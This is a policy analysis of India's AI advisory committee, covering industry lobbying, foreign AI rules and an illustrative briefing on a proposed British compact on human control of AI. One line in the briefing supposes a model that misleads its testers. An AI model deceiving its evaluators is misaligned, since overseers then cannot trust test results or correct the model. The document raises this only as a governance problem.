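In its published response to the Guidelines, NASSCOM said the government should rely on existing statutes, "identify real gaps" and make targeted amendments before considering any law that covers all sectors, according to Lokmat Times' *India's AI guidelines favour coordination over control*. NASSCOM called the statement that India did not need a separate law at this stage "a near-verbatim reflection of our position".

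The order NASSCOM proposes is sensible, and finding the gaps is the committee's job. The government seems to have skipped this step, or at least has not published the results. NASSCOM's representative could fairly ask the secretary which gap makes a new statute necessary.

The association's evidence is less convincing. The association says India should learn from actual incidents and avoid regulating hypothetical harms. But the national incidents database does not seem to exist yet, and NASSCOM has praised the plan to make it non-punitive. If companies don't report incidents, their lobbyists can keep calling the harms hypothetical. Waiting for incidents is also a poor strategy because the first one could be a successful attack on the payments system.

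NASSCOM may have changed its mind since Vaishnaw and Krishnan publicly supported a law. It might decide that one national statute is better for its members than a dozen sets of sectoral rules, or it might concentrate on keeping the statute short.

DSCI and MAIT do not seem to have taken a public position on a separate law. *NASSCOM & DSCI feedback to the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India* (2022) was a joint response to a consultation on AI in telecoms, but that doesn't prove the two associations agree now. MAIT's members make hardware, so they might care less about duties on AI models than about whether the government treats a laptop that runs one as an AI product.

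Companies have other ways to reach ministers. Vaishnaw said in June that the government was already discussing a new law with industry. On 16 July the Association for Competitive Technology (ACT), which has no seat on the committee, wrote directly to the Group about its mandate (*Perspectives of the Association for Competitive Technology*, 2026).

The public will have to wait for the consultation paper, and MeitY may not make it easy to respond. When it consulted on the draft Guidelines in 2025, it first allowed only 20 days. It extended the deadline after complaints, but took comments only through an online form and published the documents only in English, according to the Internet Freedom Foundation (2025).

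### What the committee could add

The committee could start by explaining, in a few pages, what has changed since December 2025. Ravindran could list the new capabilities that worry ministers, say how good the evidence is for each, and identify which ones existing law can handle. If most of the worrying developments were new kinds of fraud, the government might need more police officers who understand AI rather than a new statute. The case for new powers would be much stronger if most of them concerned models that only their developers can test.

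Technical experts could also improve the drafting. By testing definitions on real products, they could quickly catch problems like the one MeitY had with the word "untested" in 2024. They could check, for example, whether a duty on "AI developers" would cover a student who adapts a free model for a college project, or the developers of all 20 Indian language models that the IndiaAI Mission has selected, eight of which are small. A lawyer would still have to write the clauses, and the committee has no known lawyer.

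Finally, the professors could check what companies say about costs and technical limits. If NASSCOM said that its members could not keep records of what their AI agents do, Moona, who has spent his career on computer systems, could ask what the records would contain and how much storage they would take. The claim might be true for a small startup but not for Google. This works only if the professors see industry's arguments in time and have a way to tell ministers when they disagree. They would be checking the claims of half the committee, under a chair who has already said publicly that India probably needs a law.

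No public document or news report shows that MeitY consulted the committee on the consultation paper, although the committee's duty to identify regulatory gaps would make it an obvious body to ask. Vaishnaw asked "the department" to produce the paper, and Nadkarni's August article mentions the committee only as the body that supports the Group. Krishnan made his statements as secretary of the ministry, so they do not count as the committee's advice. MeitY named members of the drafting committee in the Guidelines, and it could settle the question by listing everyone who contributed to the paper when it is published.

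## Advising on India's position abroad

The last two tasks in MeitY's memorandum are to "track global developments in AI policy and governance" and to provide inputs on India's "diplomatic engagements on AI governance". The memorandum names no countries to watch or forums to prepare for. Tech Observer wrote that the committee would advise on India's positions in the G20, the Global Partnership on AI and bilateral technology dialogues, but this list is a sensible guess by its reporters.

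MeitY's wording limits the committee's diplomatic advice to AI governance, perhaps by accident, while much of what India negotiates on AI concerns chips, minerals and energy. In November 2026 India joined nine other countries in the San Francisco Declaration, a US-led pact on AI supply chains and technology security, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Joins US-Led Pact on AI Supply Chains* (2026). The partners want to protect supplies of critical minerals, chip design and energy networks, according to Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* (2026). MAIT's hardware makers probably know more about supply chains than about any other diplomatic subject, but on a strict reading, MeitY has not asked for their advice on them.

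### Where India takes part

The main forums produce statements, shared definitions, scientific assessments and testing methods, but none can make law for India. Each of these outputs requires a different kind of help.

| Forum | What it decides | Advice that would help India |
|---|---|---|
| G20 | Leaders of the largest economies agree on joint statements, which are not legally binding | Whether the proposed wording describes anything an engineer could test |
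| Global Partnership on AI, part of the OECD since 2024 | Member governments develop shared principles, definitions and research | Whether a common definition of an "AI incident" would suit India's planned database |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Its 40 experts assess the evidence and do not make policy | Indian evidence the panel might miss, such as how models fail in Indian languages |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Governments and others exchange views, without binding decisions | A short guide to which of the panel's findings matter to India |
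| International network of AI safety institutes | Institutes compare and develop methods for testing models | Advice from people who test models themselves |
| AI summits | Governments sign declarations and companies make voluntary promises | A check on whether the companies kept their promises |

India has more influence in some international AI bodies than its formal status suggests. It is not a member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose AI principles are widely used, but it takes part in the Global Partnership on AI on equal terms with countries that are. Its position in the network of AI safety institutes is weaker. India was not among the ten members that launched it in November 2024, and it is unclear whether it has joined since.

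The UN forums are the easiest for the committee to follow because Ravindran sits on the scientific panel. He can also tell ministers which of the panel's findings are well supported.

Somebody has to follow up on the promises made at the summits. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, leading AI companies promised to improve how they test their models in different languages. The committee could ask each company for its results in Hindi, Tamil and Marathi, and tell the Group which ones replied. This would take a few emails and some reading, and India has a better claim than anyone to ask because it hosted the summit.

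India also discusses AI in smaller groups. The Ministry of External Affairs lists the Quad (India, the United States, Japan and Australia) and BRICS, which includes China and Russia, among the places where it helps shape norms on AI. Its technology division has also dealt with an AI programme of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, another group that includes China and Russia. A phrase that India accepts in one of these groups may cause it difficulty in another. If India endorsed "sovereign control" of AI at a BRICS meeting, for example, American negotiators might ask whether it still supported the free movement of data. Somebody has to compare the texts India agrees to in each group, and a small standing committee could do this well.

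### How to track a foreign rule

The Ministry of External Affairs says its New, Emerging and Strategic Technologies (NEST) division already circulates a monthly newsletter on technology developments abroad that have implications for India. Ministers need TPEC to assess whether a foreign rule works and whether it would work in India, rather than duplicate that newsletter.

For each rule, the committee would have to find out what it requires, whether it is in force, what effects it has had and how India differs. The table gives brief answers for three sets of rules.

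| | EU rules on general-purpose AI models | South Korea's AI Basic Act | China's labelling rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main requirements | Developers document their models and summarise the training data; those with the most powerful models also assess serious risks and report incidents | Companies tell users about generative AI, and manage risks in "high-impact" uses such as health care | AI-generated text, images, audio and video carry visible labels and hidden metadata; platforms check for them |
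| In force? | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Since January 2026, but with a grace period of at least a year before fines | Since September 2025 |
| Evidence of effects | The AI Office has questioned two developers about incidents; too early to see results | Little so far, partly because of the grace period | Official accounts of enforcement, but few independent measurements |
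| What differs in India | No authority has comparable powers over developers | Enforcement is spread across many regulators | Courts can review limits on speech, and the labelling rules exempt text |

The dates need regular checking. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's August 2026 start date for rules on high-risk uses such as recruitment software. An adviser relying on the timetable in the 2024 text would have misled ministers about how much regulation European companies faced.

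Supporters of an Indian AI law could reasonably cite South Korea's comprehensive AI statute as a precedent, but it is less strict than it may look from abroad. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, or roughly 20,000 US dollars, which a large company would hardly notice. India could still learn from how Korean companies behave during the grace period before fines begin. If they start labelling their products and assessing risks during that time, clear duties may matter more than heavy penalties. If they do nothing until the fines begin, India should be sceptical of voluntary measures too.

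MeitY has to decide whether to require a label that stays on screen throughout a video, as it proposed in April. China's rules require a label only at the start of the video and near the player, and make labels in the middle or at the end optional. The committee could have students collect a few hundred synthetic clips from Chinese and Indian platforms and count how many still carry a label after other users have copied and reposted them. If the Chinese labels mostly survive, India may not need a continuous one. If people crop them out within hours, the case for MeitY's proposal is stronger, although a determined fraudster would crop out a continuous label too.

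The EU's rules apply to companies anywhere that offer AI models or systems in the EU, so some of NASSCOM's members must already comply. The association could ask these members what compliance cost and whether they changed their products. This evidence would be easy to collect, and a ministry would struggle to get it otherwise. But companies that oppose a similar law in India have a reason to exaggerate the cost, so the professors should ask to see how the members calculated it.

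Tracking foreign practice is most likely to go wrong when an adviser starts with a conclusion. A minister who wants an AI law can cite South Korea, and an association that doesn't want one can cite delays in Europe. According to Tech Observer, the Guidelines ask the committee to consider India's social, economic and strategic context when it draws on foreign practice. This is good advice, but it's also easy to dismiss any rule by saying that India is different, so the committee should have to name the difference and explain why it matters. For example, a rule that relies on people reading a written notice will protect fewer people in a country where many use their phones mainly by voice.

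### Who would carry the advice

The foreign ministry has no seat on the committee or its parent Group. In the Guidelines, MeitY had proposed a seat for it on the Group, but the foreign ministry is not among the members Nadkarni listed in April. MeitY also did not send the foreign ministry a copy of the committee's memorandum.

The Group prepares India's position on AI governance without a diplomat present, though diplomats may then have to defend it. This is odd because the foreign ministry says that it coordinates India's international work on technology, negotiates partnerships and looks after India's strategic interests in multilateral talks on technology governance.

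Several offices represent India on AI. Jitin Prasada, vice-chair of the Group, led the Indian delegation to a G20 meeting of innovation ministers in the United States in September, according to India Education Diary's *Union Minister of State Jitin Prasada participates in the G20 Innovation Ministers’ Meeting* (2026). He is also minister of state for commerce, which could help when AI comes up in trade talks. The Principal Scientific Adviser's office convened a three-day Technology Dialogue in Bengaluru with the foreign ministry and others, including a session on technology diplomacy with speakers from France and Denmark, according to IANS's *India advances global tech diplomacy, cooperation through Technology Dialogue 2026* (2026). On 3 December, the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said that AI would reshape the global order and make national capabilities and trusted partnerships crucial,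 according to Hindustan Times' *AI to reshape global order, India needs stronger capabilities, trusted partnerships* (2026).

The foreign ministry's absence therefore matters less when Prasada or Vaishnaw leads the delegation, because the committee's advice can then reach the negotiator through the Group. The National Security Council Secretariat also has a seat in the Group, which should help with security partnerships.

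The problem is greater at the UN, where career diplomats do most of the negotiating. Suppose another delegation offers to replace "human control" with "human oversight" on the last night of talks. An Indian diplomat in New York would need to know within the hour whether the change matters. It might matter a lot, because a person can oversee a system by reading its logs without being able to stop it. Ravindran could explain this in two minutes, but MeitY has given diplomats no way to reach the committee except through its own secretary.

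The committee also needs to hear from diplomats. They know which phrases China will never accept, what the United States wants in return for access to chips, and which smaller countries look to India for leadership. Without this knowledge, the committee could produce technically excellent advice that has no chance of being accepted in a negotiation.

There are reasons to keep the foreign ministry off TPEC. The committee is meant to be small and expert, and a diplomat who changes postings every few years may not add much on machine learning. These reasons are much weaker for the Group, which already has ten members from across the government. Giving the foreign secretary a seat on the Group and the head of the NEST division a standing invitation to TPEC would solve most of the problem.

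### Parliament's call for a written strategy

The parliamentary Standing Committee on External Affairs, headed by the opposition MP Shashi Tharoor, was surprised in October 2026 that India had no single written strategy linking technology with its foreign policy, according to Hindustan Times' *Parl panel seeks public tech strategy, new coordination body* (2026). The MPs reportedly asked for a public "technology vision and strategy document" and a new body to coordinate the work. The newspaper wrote that it had "learnt" they also wanted a separate "technology diplomacy strategy" for the foreign ministry, so the published wording of that recommendation could differ.

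The MPs had studied the subject for some months. PRS India's *External Affairs* records that on 2 February they heard from the foreign ministry, MeitY and NASSCOM on India's role in technology diplomacy and digital governance. On 18 March they also discussed the outcomes of the New Delhi summit, at a meeting mainly about the conflict in West Asia, according to News On AIR's *MEA representatives brief Parliamentary Standing Committee on West Asia conflict* (2026). Two months after the February hearing, MeitY created TPEC with itself as chair and gave NASSCOM a seat, but did not include the foreign ministry.

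India may have a consistent policy without writing it down in one place. A public strategy would also show other governments where India might compromise. The foreign ministry could keep its negotiating limits in a confidential annex, but it would then have to make sure the public part was still useful.

The lack of a strategy is a practical problem for TPEC because advisers can't give good "inputs" on a negotiation unless they know what their government wants from it. India might care most about getting access to the best foreign models, building its own, or speaking for developing countries. These aims can conflict. For example, a rule requiring every developer to publish its safety tests would help Indian officials judge American models, but it would add to the work of an Indian company with 20 engineers.

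The government had not published a reply to the October report by 6 December. The foreign ministry usually has three months to respond, so it may not reply before 2027. The closest thing to a reply is an earlier exchange about foreign policy as a whole. In a report on the ministry's budget for 2026–27, the same MPs recommended that it "must articulate a formal foreign policy document", according to ThePrint. The ministry had told them that no single formal document existed and that it saw no obstacles to producing one.

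### An illustration: the Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 in 2027 and wants members to agree on a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, set out four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
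- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain has put international agreement on AI rules ahead of its own legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Its AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting scheduled for mid-December in Miami. India is a member of the G20, so the Group will need a view on them.

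The questions below illustrate what a TPEC briefing would have to answer. They do not come from the committee, and there is no public evidence that it has written one.

**Technical questions**

- *What would count as control?* A company can switch off a chatbot that runs in its own data centre. Nobody can recall a model that its developer has released for anyone to download. Indian universities and start-ups build on such models, so India would need to know whether the Compact would restrict them.
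- *Can anyone test for it?* The British institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If so, governments would be promising something that nobody yet knows how to deliver. India might do better to ask for specific tests.
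- *How strong is the evidence of danger?* The institute told Burnham that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, but that it remained "highly uncertain", according to a transcript that the MP Liam Byrne published as *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Burnham also told MPs that British organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Attacks may have increased, or victims may have become better at recognising them. CERT-In could check whether its own reports show the same pattern.
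- *Who would check the developers?* Burnham suggested that independent experts might work inside the AI companies. India's AI Safety Institute probably has too few staff to send anyone abroad for long, but Britain has offered its institute's expertise to other countries. India could ask for joint tests in Indian languages.

**Policy questions**

- *What could the inspectors publish?* In the same session, Byrne complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about its use of AI for safety. India would gain little from independent checks if it could not read the results.
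- *Who would report incidents, and how fast?* CERT-In requires reports of cyber incidents within six hours, while a British bill would allow 24 hours for serious attacks on essential services. Neither deadline suits a model that misleads its testers, since it may take weeks to establish what happened.
- *Could India lose access to the best models?* Everyone wants to keep AI from bad actors, but somebody has to decide who they are. India, which was seeking access to an Anthropic model in July, would want a written assurance that new controls would not shut out its own defenders.
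- *How would India carry out its promises?* It has no law that clearly lets officials demand safety tests from developers. It could sign anyway and legislate later, but other governments might then doubt its word.
- *Who else would sign?* The plan needs the United States and China on board, according to Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026). Without them, the Compact would miss most of the companies it is meant to restrain. India works with the Americans in the Quad and the Chinese in BRICS, so Britain has good reason to want its support early.

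Given these answers, the committee would probably recommend conditional support. Few Indian companies develop the most powerful models, so foreign developers would bear most of the cost of the second and third guardrails, and India would learn more about systems that its banks and hospitals use. The fourth guardrail is the riskiest for India because the country could lose access to models. The Group could therefore support openness and independent checks while asking for guaranteed access to models for defensive testing. An opponent might reply that rules written for today's American companies will bind Indian ones in five years. The committee could answer by proposing that the duties apply only to models above a certain capability level, with regular review.

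Ravindran could handle most of the technical questions, and DSCI could help with incident reporting. The questions about access, law and other countries' intentions need a lawyer and a diplomat, and no known member of the committee is either.

India had an early chance to ask Britain some of these questions. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, began a five-day visit to India on 3 December and was due to meet Indian ministers. The Cabinet Office's *British AI innovators team up with leading Indian tech firms* (2026) describes four company trials, a student hackathon and the two countries' existing Technology Security Initiative. It does not mention the Compact, though the ministers may have discussed it in private.
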